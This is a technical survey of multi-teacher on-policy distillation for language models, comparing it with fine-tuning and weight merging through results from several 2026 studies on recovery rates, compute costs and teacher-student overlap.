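Each rollout has to pass through a specialist, and a dozen large specialists need a lot of memory. Ma and colleagues run each one as a separate service outside the training program. As soon as the student finishes a rollout, the program sends it to the right service for scoring and continues generating others, so scoring added almost no measurable time. Every specialist has to stay loaded on its own processors, which requires a lot of hardware when there are many large specialists.

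The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* loads one of its twelve specialists at a time onto a separate group of graphics processors (GPUs) and keeps copies of all twelve in ordinary memory. It groups the rollouts by specialist so that several batches in a row can use the same one before a swap. Only one specialist processes each rollout, so the amount of processing depends on the number of rollouts, not the number of specialists. DeepSeek's system instead keeps its teachers' parameters in central storage and loads them on demand. It is designed to support a practically unlimited number of teachers, each with up to trillions of parameters.

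Chang and colleagues save on hardware by swapping specialists onto the same GPUs that train the student. Solar Open 2's developers used extra machines instead, because swapping pauses training while the specialist processes text. Even so, Chang and colleagues' system trained 3.3 times as fast as the public code of Open-MOPD, another version of the method.

Matching probabilities over the full vocabulary requires sending a lot of data from the specialist to the student. Solar Open 2 has 196,608 tokens in its vocabulary, and a specialist's scores for all of them at every position in one small batch would take about 26 gigabytes. But a language model computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal values, here 4,096 per position, by a fixed matrix. The specialist therefore sends only the short list, which is 48 times smaller, and the student's side recomputes the scores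 a section at a time. DeepSeek uses the same approach, which avoids having to approximate the loss.

The software that generates the rollouts can introduce errors. When DeepSeek's computing cluster interrupts a rollout, the system resumes it from a saved record of its tokens. Restarting it would favour short answers, since long ones are more likely to be interrupted, and the student would learn to write less. In *Motif 3* (2026), the copy of the student that writes the rollouts can give a token a different probability from the copy in training. The developers leave a token out of the update if the training copy's probability is less than half or more than five times the writing copy's.

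### How developers have adapted it

DeepSeek trained its previous model, V3.2, partly by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it kept most of the process but replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. Some specialists differ in how long they reason rather than in subject. V4 has three modes, from quick answers to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them with different penalties on length. The combined model switches between modes according to its instructions and the format of the response.

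Motif Technologies had 13 kinds of automatic grader for Motif 3, but it grouped tasks with similar grading and trained only six specialists by reinforcement learning. It trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, on successful examples instead. Beam's developers had two specialists and chose between them for each rollout according to the type of task.

| Model | Teachers | Student's starting point | Loss |
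|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in five domains | General fine-tuning | Reverse KL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Not specified | Reverse KL, full vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in several domains | Reverse KL, full vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | Seven | General fine-tuning | Reverse KL, single token |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Four, plus the student itself, in one of two stages | Reinforcement learning checkpoint | Token advantages, with a smoothed target in the second stage |
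| Micius-Flash | Four | Fine-tuning | Forward KL, top 32 tokens plus the rest |
| OvisOCR3 | One per domain | Merged model | Top-$k$ tokens |

NVIDIA runs distillation in several rounds. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the student went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a preliminary round of MOPD before the main rounds began. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA started the student from the same checkpoint as its specialists. In one stage, 30% of the training used a specialist in alignment (here, conduct towards users) as the teacher, and 20% used each of three specialists in images and video. The remaining 10% used a "self-anchor", presumably a frozen earlier copy of the student that helps preserve what it could already do. NVIDIA found that scores improved at different rates and that some peaked within a few steps and then fell, so no single stopping point is best for every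 skill.

The student's starting point can make a large difference. Chang and colleagues trained five specialists from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that accepts images and text, and tried several starting points for the student. The table gives average scores over five domains and 19 tests. Using the best specialist for each domain would give an average of 70.9.

| Student's starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
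|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Model fine-tuned on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Specialist in reading documents | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of the five specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |

The original model needed 200 updates to reach the score that the merged model had before any distillation. The choice between good starting points mattered little, since the last two rows differ by only 0.1 after training. Starting from the merged model instead of the original one had a much larger effect than other choices, such as how often to draw prompts from each domain.

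Developers no longer have to write all of this software themselves. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes ready-made versions in three training toolkits. Of these, verl offers both single-token reverse KL and top-$k$ forward KL, and Tinker includes an example with several teachers.

A developer can also add the original task rewards to the distillation loss, which could let the student surpass its specialists. Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 leave these rewards out. Solar Open 2's developers argue that each specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it trained on, and they chose a simpler process over the chance of a better student. Leaving out the rewards also avoids the combination of rewards and imitation that led to endless cycling in Czarnecki and colleagues' counterexample. Solar Open 2's developers add that without rewards, the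 student has no grader to exploit during distillation. But a specialist may already have learned to exploit its own grader. Its probabilities would then favour the exploit, and there would be no separate reward to correct the student.

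## Choosing between distillation, fine-tuning and merging weights

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, MOPD kept more of the specialists' gains than fine-tuning on their outputs or merging their weights. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Roy Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University argue that much of MOPD's reported advantage comes from how studies set up their comparisons.

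### Four training methods, each tuned separately

Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two sets of specialists. The mixed set covers mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent set covers database queries, household tasks in a simulated home described in text, and shopping on a simulated website. The team trained both sets from each of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then combined each set in four ways:

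- **Fine-tuning.** The student learns to predict each token of the specialists' recorded rollouts.
- **Soft-label distillation.** The student reads the same recordings but learns to match the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token, using forward KL.
- **A hybrid.** The student writes its own response and the specialist scores it, using reverse KL. In tasks with several rounds, the earlier rounds come from the specialist's recording, so training needs no live environment.
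- **MOPD.** The student completes every round itself, so tasks with several rounds need a live environment.

All four methods used the same prompts, and the recordings included only the specialist's successful rollouts. The team tried up to five learning rates for each combination of method, model and set. It used separate validation data to choose the best checkpoint and trained every final version three times with different random seeds. It also tested the best merge it could find and a model trained jointly on all the tasks.

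The results in the table are averages over the four models, except the GPU-hours, which are for the 8-billion-parameter model. The "other skills" column gives the change in points on tests of skills the specialists weren't trained in.

| Method | Recovery, mixed set | Recovery, agent set | Other skills | GPU-hours, mixed set | GPU-hours, agent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97% | 97% | −3.6 | 26 | 18 |
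| Soft-label distillation | 98% | 96% | −4.0 | 52 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 97% | 96% | −3.3 | 161 | 356 |
| MOPD | 97% | 97% | −2.5 | 383 | 416 |
| Best merge | 97% | 88% | −2.7 | none | none |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 98% | 99% | −1.1 | – | – |

For any one model, the four training methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points on the mixed set and 4.6 on the agent set. Runs of the same method with different seeds often varied by two or three points, so the differences between methods are no reason to prefer one. MOPD preserved other skills slightly better than fine-tuning on average, but did worse in two of the eight comparisons.

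Methods with similar scores can behave differently. All four methods shortened the 8-billion-parameter student's responses by 23% to 29% on the tasks in the mixed set and lengthened them by 22% to 67% on the agent tasks. MOPD changed the length most in both cases.

### Where the computing time goes

On the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD used 14.8 times as many training GPU-hours as fine-tuning did on the mixed set and 23.1 times as many on the agent set. For MOPD and the hybrid, generating the student's rollouts, including any interaction with the environment, took about 87% to 96% of each training step's time. Scoring by the specialists took at most 2.6%, so running the specialists faster would save little.

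These ratios exclude the GPU-hours used to generate the specialists' recordings, 13.6 for the mixed set and 45.3 for the agent set. Including them for a single fine-tuning run reduces the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. But a developer can reuse the recordings in later runs, whereas MOPD needs new rollouts every time. Trying five learning rates on the agent set would take about 135 GPU-hours with fine-tuning, including the recordings, and about 2,080 with MOPD. None of these figures include training the specialists.

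### Why fine-tuning can keep up

Exposure bias should hurt fine-tuning most on long agent tasks. Xie and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the damage can be small. Let $L$ be the KL divergence between specialist and student, added up over all the tokens of a rollout and averaged over the specialist's rollouts. Then

$$|\text{specialist's success rate} - \text{student's success rate}| \le \sqrt{L/2}$$

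If $L$ is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. The same limit holds if $L$ is measured on the student's rollouts, as in MOPD. For a given $L$, the limit does not depend on the number of steps, whereas the loss in the older result can grow with the square of that number.

However, $L$ is a sum and usually grows with the length of the rollout. Once it passes 2, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. To keep $L$ below 2 over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.0002 per token. The proof also assumes unfiltered recordings, whereas the experiments used only successful ones. The proof shows that fine-tuning can match MOPD in principle, but the evidence that it does so in practice comes from the experiments.

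### Larger teachers separate the methods

The methods did differ when Xie and colleagues distilled specialists with 8 billion parameters into a student with 1.7 billion:

| Method | Recovery, mixed set | Other skills | Recovery, agent set | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Soft-label distillation | 88.6% | −8.4 | 93.0% | −11.7 |
| Hybrid | 80.9% | −3.0 | 78.9% | −1.1 |
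| MOPD | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

Fine-tuning recovered far more of the trained skills than MOPD did, but it also lost far more of the others. For the agent set, those other skills include mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. Fine-tuning on specialists of the student's own size had lowered scores on them by only 5.4 points. One likely reason the two methods differ is that MOPD adjusts text the student already tends to write, while fine-tuning trains the student on text it would rarely have written.

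A student can improve with larger teachers even as its recovery rate falls, because larger teachers also set a higher target. On AIME 2024, the MOPD student scored 31.7% with the larger teachers and 19.4% with the smaller ones, while the fine-tuned student scored 38.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

### Four published comparisons, run again

Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had clearly beaten fine-tuning. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combined specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following, all trained from the student's own checkpoint. The other three studies, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, each distilled a single teacher into a smaller student. They covered school mathematics, simulated household tasks, and mathematics with a programming tool.

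In the re-runs, both methods had their learning rates tuned separately, and fine-tuning used only the teachers' successful outputs.

| Study | Fine-tuning, published | On-policy, published | Fine-tuning, re-run | On-policy, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

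In the re-runs, on-policy distillation's lead over fine-tuning fell from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8, for different reasons in different papers. SKD's published code trained the student to predict the prompts as well as the answers, and used the same learning rate for both methods. In the TCOD re-run, fine-tuning reached 65.7 before its settings were tuned. That re-run trained the student on every action in a task, whereas the software's default is to train it only on the last message.

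On-policy distillation still scored higher in all four re-runs, though by half a point or less in two of them. In three re-runs, the team tuned the settings on the same tests it used for the final scores, which may inflate both methods' scores.

The first row needs a correction because the published 25.7 is the score of Open-MOPD's starting model, before it learned from the specialists. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned that model on filtered specialist outputs, its score rose only to 26.5. The published lead over actual fine-tuning was therefore 4.7 points, still well above the 0.5 points in the re-run.

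### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares recovery rates from four studies. "Plain MOPD" means MOPD without the improvements that some of the studies propose.

| Study | Training of the specialists | Fine-tuning on their outputs | Plain MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 8-billion model, mixed set | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 98% |
| Ma and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 82% | 94% |
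| Gao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13% | 36% |
| *Branch and Consolidate*, six specialists | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 11% | 30% |

Results for plain MOPD vary across the studies almost as much as those for fine-tuning, so the studies disagree about more than the value of the student's own rollouts. The last two studies report high recovery rates for their own methods, but those rates depend on further changes to MOPD. Gao and colleagues raised recovery from 36% to 83% mainly by changing how much each kind of task counted in training.

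Across five learning rates, the 8-billion-parameter model's validation score after fine-tuning varied by 8.5 points on the mixed set and 11.3 on the agent set. Fine-tuning and soft-label distillation generally needed rates about five times as high as MOPD and the hybrid did, so comparing all the methods at one rate puts some of them at a disadvantage.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, filtered fine-tuning recovered only 10.7%. The paper used the learning rate of its own method, one in a million, for every trained baseline. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best at rates 2 to 20 times higher. *Branch and Consolidate* used a larger model, which may need a different rate, but without a separate search for fine-tuning's learning rate, the 10.7% is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues do not give the settings of their fine-tuning baseline, so it is hard to judge whether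 their comparison is fair.

**Filtering.** Keeping only successful recordings raised recovery for fine-tuning by 6.5 percentage points on the mixed set and 7.0 on the agent set, but by at most 1.6 for MOPD and the hybrid. The small gain for MOPD is expected, since it takes only the prompts from the recordings.

The fine-tuned student's low result in *Open-MOPD* came largely from instruction following, where its average score fell from 41.5 to 36.9. In mathematics, it recovered 87% of the gain. The fine-tuned student in the re-run scored 46.4 in instruction following, apparently because the training settings were different. Filtering alone cannot explain the original result, because Gao and colleagues filtered the outputs too.

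Any simple method is probably less effective when the specialists are far from the student. Specialists trained only by reinforcement learning usually stay close to their starting checkpoint, but Kuaishou's went through large-scale fine-tuning first and moved further away. Fine-tuning, merging and plain MOPD each recovered less than half of those specialists' gains.

It is less clear that distance favours MOPD. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the larger teachers presumably also differed more from the student, and MOPD recovered the least with them. But Xie and colleagues changed the teachers' size as well as their distance, and Kuaishou did not tune the baselines in its experiment. A fair test would use distant specialists of the student's size and tune each method separately.

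### Three ways to merge weights

Merging requires specialists with the same architecture, and in practice they start from the same checkpoint. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of that checkpoint and $\theta_d$ those of specialist $d$. The difference $\tau_d = \theta_d - \theta_0$ is the specialist's task vector, which gives the change in each parameter from training.

**Averaging** gives each of the $K$ specialists the same weight:

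$$\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_d \theta_d = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_d \tau_d$$

**Task arithmetic** lets the developer choose a coefficient $c_d$ for each specialist:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,\tau_d$$

Averaging the weights of $K$ specialists is task arithmetic with every coefficient set to $1/K$. With three specialists, each specialist's changes shrink to a third of their size.

**TIES** also deals with conflicts between specialists. It first discards the smaller entries of each task vector. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and ignores specialists that moved the parameter the other way. If $A$ is the set of specialists that remain for a parameter, the merged value is

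$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{c}{|A|}\sum_{d\in A}\tau_d$$

where $|A|$ is the number of specialists in the set and $c$ is a coefficient.

Suppose three specialists changed one parameter by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, and all three changes are large enough to keep. Averaging adds 0.13 to the parameter, since most of the changes cancel. Task arithmetic with coefficients of 0.7 adds 0.28. TIES with $c = 1$ adds 0.45, because it drops the third specialist's −0.5 to protect the other two changes.

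The table gives recovery rates for the three methods. The first row shows scores on the validation data that Xie and colleagues used to choose the final merge.

| Study | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 8-billion model, mixed set | 54% | 106% | 104% |
| Ma and colleagues | 33% | 86% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 33% | 72% | – |
| *Branch and Consolidate*, six specialists | 24% | 37% | 42% |

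Averaging the weights did worst in every study, probably because it shrinks each specialist's changes so much. Task arithmetic did far better, and in Gao and colleagues' study it recovered twice as much as plain MOPD. The merge in the first row recovered 98.9% on final tests.

The results of task arithmetic depend heavily on its coefficients. On the mixed set, a coefficient of 1.3 for the mathematics specialist recovered 83% of the gain in mathematics. Raising it to 1.6, with the other two coefficients unchanged, made the model far worse at mathematics than the starting checkpoint, with a recovery of −118%. Computing a merge takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but a developer has to test each candidate on GPUs. For one of the smaller models, Xie and colleagues tried 64 merges of the agent set and recovered only 78% of the gain.

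### When merging is enough

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, explain why merging can match distillation when the specialists are close together. MOPD minimises the reverse KL between the student and each specialist. At a specialist's own parameters, this divergence is zero and cannot fall any further, so nearby it rises roughly with the square of the distance. Adding up the domains gives

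$$\text{MOPD loss} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_d p_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)^\top F_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)$$

where $p_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ in training. The Fisher matrix $F_d$ measures how strongly the specialist's output probabilities respond to changes in each parameter. The lowest point of this approximate loss is an average of the specialists in which each parameter counts for more if the specialist is sensitive to it.

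Suppose a parameter is 1 in a mathematics specialist and 3 in a programming specialist, and the two domains count equally. If the mathematics specialist is nine times as sensitive to the parameter, the best merged value is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10, or 1.2. Plain averaging would give 2, which would disturb the mathematics specialist's behaviour much more.

The approximation error grows with the cube of the distance, so the argument weakens as the specialists move apart. A full Fisher matrix is also far too large to compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore use task arithmetic and choose coefficients that minimize the largest remaining mismatch in any domain. They estimate the mismatches from the models' probabilities on prompts without answers.

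With the specialists from *Open-MOPD*, this merge scored 32.5 without any training, against 30.9 for the published distilled student. Adding part of a separately trained mathematics branch to the merge raised the score to 33.0, but further joint distillation from the merged model lowered it. By contrast, Chang and colleagues' simpler merge of five specialists gained about two points from distillation. Their equal-weight merge probably left more for distillation to recover, so it makes sense to test the merged model before deciding whether to distil.

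Merging was less reliable in three situations:

- **The specialists' tasks overlap.** Averaged over four models, the merges that Xie and colleagues selected recovered 96.6% on the mixed set but 87.9% on the agent set, whose specialists all learned long interactive tasks.
- **The model is small.** Averaged over both sets, the merges recovered 99.0% with 8 billion parameters and 87.3% with 1.7 billion.
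- **The specialists have moved far from the start.** In *Branch and Consolidate*, averaging recovered 74% of one specialist's gain in understanding business content, but left general reasoning below the starting model. When the team moved the starting model's parameters gradually towards those of the reasoning specialist, little of the gain appeared until they were nearly the same.

A merged model that performs poorly alone can still be a good starting point for training. *No Pain, More Gain* averages the specialists' weights, then trains the result with MOPD. At regular intervals, it measures recovery in each domain and adds a small multiple of the task vector for any domain that lags behind. In Kuaishou's tests, this method recovered 80%, compared with 24% for averaging alone and 30% for plain MOPD.

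### Which route to try first

Developers of large models use both fine-tuning and MOPD. According to Xie and colleagues, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the open model Step 3.5 Flash were fine-tuned on specialists' outputs, while GLM-5, like DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, was trained with MOPD. Ma and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2 as another example of fine-tuning on specialists' rollouts. A developer may also choose a method because it suits the company's software, so these choices don't show which method is better. The separately tuned comparison only covers models up to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger ones.

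For smaller models, the evidence favours trying the cheap methods first:

| Situation | First choice | Reason and main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists of the student's size, trained from its checkpoint by reinforcement learning | Task arithmetic with tuned coefficients | Needs no training, but can fail badly with the wrong coefficients |
| The merge leaves some skills behind, or the specialists' tasks overlap | Fine-tuning on successful outputs, with its own search for a learning rate | Recovered about as much as MOPD for far fewer GPU-hours, in models of up to 8 billion parameters |
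| Tasks need a slow or costly live environment | Fine-tuning on recorded rollouts | Recordings can serve many runs, but do not show the student how to recover from its own mistakes |
| Teachers larger than the student, and only the trained skills matter | Fine-tuning | Recovered 93% to 99%, but cost 9 to 15 points on other skills |
| Teachers larger than the student, and its other skills matter too | MOPD | Lost only 2 to 3 points on other skills, but recovered just 73% to 77% |
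| Specialists that have moved far from the student | Merging, then MOPD | Beat either method alone, though no study has compared it with well-tuned fine-tuning |
| Teacher with a different tokenizer | Fine-tuning on its text | Needs no matching of tokens, but gives up the teacher's probabilities |
| No specialists yet, and one team controls all the training | Joint reinforcement learning | Recovered 92% to 104% in the tuned comparison, but a change to one task can mean restarting everything |

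## When specialists have moved far from the student

Large-scale fine-tuning can make a specialist's output very different from the student's, and the output of a teacher from another developer may have differed from the start. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes. If the student rarely produces the words the teacher would use, the scores lower the probability of most of the student's words and seldom raise the probability of better ones.

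### Measuring the distance with overlap

As in the CoPD experiments, overlap is the share of likely next tokens that two models have in common. With the $k$ most likely tokens from each model at each position $t$ of a student's rollout, it is

$$\text{overlap} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|\text{Top}_k(q_t)\cap\text{Top}_k(p_t)|}{k}\right]$$

Suppose the student's four most likely words are "so", "then", "thus" and "hence". A specialist whose list is "thus", "so", "then" and "wait" has an overlap of 0.75 at this position. Training can easily make "thus" more likely, because the student already writes it fairly often. A specialist whose list is "wait", "actually", "check" and "so" has an overlap of 0.25, and the student almost never writes the first three of those words.

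*Branch and Consolidate* measures how much the student and the specialist overlap on the 32 most likely tokens, using a fixed set of 256 prompts. The student answers each prompt, and both models then compute token probabilities at every position in the answer. The measurement requires no correct answers or training, so a developer can make it before choosing a method.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tracked overlap while training students with one teacher at a time. Overlap rose from 72% to 91% when distillation worked and hardly changed when it failed. In the successful cases, the shared tokens held 97% to 99% of the two models' combined probability.

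### A stronger teacher from outside

Ma and colleagues trained their specialists from the student's checkpoint, which makes them same-origin teachers. To test whether the shared origin matters, the team kept two specialists and replaced the mathematics one with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that is much better at mathematics but was not trained from that checkpoint. The average reverse KL per token at the start of training rose from about 0.04 to 0.19.

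The table gives recovery rates, with the original mathematics specialist still counting as 100%. The rates for each skill follow from the reported scores.

| Mathematics teacher | Loss | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin specialist | Single token | 91% | 95% | 95% | 93.7% |
| Same-origin specialist | Top-$k$ | 90% | 89% | 94% | 90.9% |
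| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Single token | −15% | 99% | 96% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Top-$k$ | −531% | 75% | 100% | −119% |

Distilling from the stronger teacher with the single-token loss made the student slightly worse at mathematics than it was before distillation, but did not harm the other two skills. With the top-$k$ loss, the student's accuracy on both mathematics tests fell below 1%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the first failure to the outside teacher often giving low probability to the student's rollouts, which made most of the advantages negative. The student's entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.21 as it narrowed its choices, and its accuracy declined steadily. Training with the top-$k$ loss broke down around step 18, with wild swings in both KL and entropy. The researchers do not explain why this loss did so much worse. One possible reason is that they clipped the single-token advantages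 but describe no similar limit for the top-$k$ loss.

The outside teacher also had nearly eight times as many parameters as the student, and larger teachers can be harder to learn from by MOPD even when their training is similar. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of origin and size, but it does show that a developer can't safely replace a specialist with the highest-scoring model available. Shared origin may also affect which unwanted traits a student picks up.

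### Why test scores do not identify a good teacher

Li and colleagues compared two teachers, each with four billion parameters and broadly similar mathematics scores. The student was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. One teacher was the standard Qwen3-4B. The other was trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, so its reasoning was probably closer to the student's. This second teacher had higher overlap with the student at the start and produced the better student. The overlap in the two runs later became about equal, but the difference in accuracy remained. An early mismatch may therefore lower the student's accuracy even if the overlap later increases.

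Even when overlap is high, the teacher must have something new to pass on. In another test, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained by the same process as its 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student improved little, although the teacher scored higher. The same teacher produced a much larger improvement after further reinforcement learning in mathematics.

They also ran distillation backwards, taking a student already improved by reinforcement learning and using its earlier checkpoint as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's behaviour even when that makes the student worse.

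Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether a teacher's scores favour right answers. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of the tokens in a rollout. Their measure, which they call informativeness, is

$$I = \mathbb{E}[\bar A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar A \mid \text{incorrect}]$$

If correct rollouts average −0.1 and incorrect ones −0.3, $I$ is the difference, 0.2, and training favours the correct ones. When the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, $I$ stayed negative for the strongest of four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter model, so that teacher's scores favoured the student's wrong answers. The paper describes this student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but its results table gives 9.4% without clipping and 13.5% with it, so the failure may be less complete than that description suggests. The same teacher did slightly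 better on average than a smaller teacher when the student had already had further training.

Clipping the advantages raised the base student's average over seven tests from 26.7 to 28.1 with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing each advantage $A$ with $\log(1+|A|)$, keeping its sign. This shrinks extreme values but preserves their order. The replacement worked best with the smaller teacher but barely helped with the larger one.

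Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation. In their experiments, even the teachers that failed tended to give correct rollouts higher scores overall. The researchers suspect that small changes to the student's behaviour made too little difference to those scores to guide training. A developer can check the first explanation by comparing a teacher's scores on correct and incorrect rollouts, but higher scores for the correct ones wouldn't rule out the second.

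### Fine-tuning warm-ups and merged starts

One remedy is to bring the student closer to the teacher before distillation begins. Li and colleagues rescued failing runs with a cold start, a period of fine-tuning on the teacher's rollouts. They also had success with prompts from the teacher's training data, but they recommend mixing in other prompts because those from the training data greatly reduced the student's entropy.

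*No Pain, More Gain* compares a warm-up with a merged start for five specialists trained from one 4-billion-parameter model, three by fine-tuning and two by reinforcement learning. The overlaps in the table come from *Branch and Consolidate*, which reuses this setting.

| | Medicine | Law | Tool use | Finance | Instruction following | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | – |
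| Overlap at the start, % | 66.2 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 84.1 | 76.9 | – |
| Starting model | 69.5 | 61.8 | 5.3 | 59.1 | 24.9 | 0% |
| Specialist | 80.7 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 59.4 | 100% |
| Plain MOPD | 69.1 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 74.3 | 56.9 | 42.8% |
| Warm-up, then MOPD | 73.9 | 68.2 | 31.6 | 71.1 | 53.4 | 59.0% |
| Equal merge, then MOPD | 72.7 | 67.6 | 11.4 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 53.8% |
| IM-MOPD | 76.6 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 86.9% |

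Plain MOPD recovered most of the gains of the two specialists with high overlap, but little of the gains of the other three. The warm-up helped those three, but most of its benefit in tool use came from the fine-tuning itself. The student scored 30.7 in tool use after the warm-up, and MOPD added only 0.9.

IM-MOPD, the paper's method of merging repeatedly during distillation, began with a coefficient of 0.2 for each specialist's task vector. Every 25 updates, it tested the student on validation data and added 0.3 to the coefficient of any skill with a recovery of 60% or less. In this run, the first check raised the coefficient for every skill except finance, and the next two raised only the one for tool use, which reached a total of 1.1 while finance stayed at 0.2.

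Both the timing and the size of these additions mattered. Applying the same total coefficients before distillation gave a recovery rate of 79.0%, while applying them all afterwards gave 23.3%, worse than plain MOPD. Distillation evidently repairs some of the damage that each merge causes.

The equal merge scored only 0.9 on tool use before distillation, but IM-MOPD raised it to 69.3. To find out why, the team let a student write the beginning of a response and had the specialist finish it. The specialists lost accuracy after even short openings by the warmed-up student, but lost less after openings by merged students. Specialists seem to be able to reach a good answer from a merged student's text, so their scores on that text are probably more useful.

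These results don't rule out a better warm-up, because the team stopped the fine-tuning at about 30% recovery and reports only one configuration for each model size. IM-MOPD was also sensitive to its settings. Reducing the additions from 0.3 to 0.2 lowered its tool-use score from 69.3 to 36.8, although average recovery was still 80.3%.

The choice of coefficients mattered much less in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Their equal merge of five image-and-text specialists closed 74% of the gap between the original model and the best specialists before distillation. They also tried nine merges with coefficients fitted to the specialists' probabilities. The average scores of these merges differed by up to 3.1 points before distillation and up to 1.1 points afterwards, and the best one matched the equal merge in the end. Starting from the single strongest specialist also worked, but its average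 score in science and mathematics fell from 71.5 to 66.4, then partly recovered. An equal merge is therefore a sensible first choice, and adjusting the coefficients is most worthwhile when the equal merge almost loses a skill.

Another option is to train in rounds, starting new specialists from the latest combined model. Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics and instruction following, and average recovery of the original specialists' gains rose from 93.7% to 98.6%. They did not test whether shorter rounds keep specialists closer to the student.

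### A recipe for six distant specialists

*Branch and Consolidate* combines several remedies. Its student is an internal model that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, developed from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The overlap between the student and its six specialists ranged from 68.8% for general reasoning to 85.5% for perception, the interpretation of images and video. The recipe works as follows:

1. **Merge.** The team averages the weights of the original student and all six specialists. This raised overlap by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, most of all for general reasoning.
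2. **Select prompts.** The original student and the relevant specialist each answer a prompt once. The team keeps the prompts that only the specialist answers correctly. For open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, it keeps those with the largest difference in score.
3. **Distil.** The merged student trains by MOPD, with equal weight for each specialist. The loss is a reverse KL over the specialist's 32 most likely tokens plus one category for all the others.
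4. **Replay errors.** Prompts that the student fails go into a pool. After the first quarter of training, each batch includes some of them, and the student writes a new rollout each time. A prompt leaves the pool once the student answers it correctly.
5. **Add a self-teacher.** A frozen copy of the merged model acts as a seventh teacher, with the same weight as each specialist. It scores the student on prompts that the original student could already answer, which limits how far the student moves from its starting point.
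6. **Refine.** The team merges any specialist whose skill still lags back into the student and distils briefly again.

The main stage took 164 updates and 550 GPU-hours. General reasoning was then the only skill with less than 50% recovery on validation data, so the team averaged the student's weights with those of the reasoning specialist. This raised the student's overlap with that specialist from 77% to 86%, but lowered its overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist to 78%. The team therefore used both specialists as teachers during the refinement, with a frozen copy of the pre-merge student as the teacher for the other four skills. The refinement took ten updates and 35 GPU-hours.

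| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Plain MOPD | IM-MOPD | Before refinement | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
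| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 100% | 30.0% | 79.8% | 91.3% | 97.0% |

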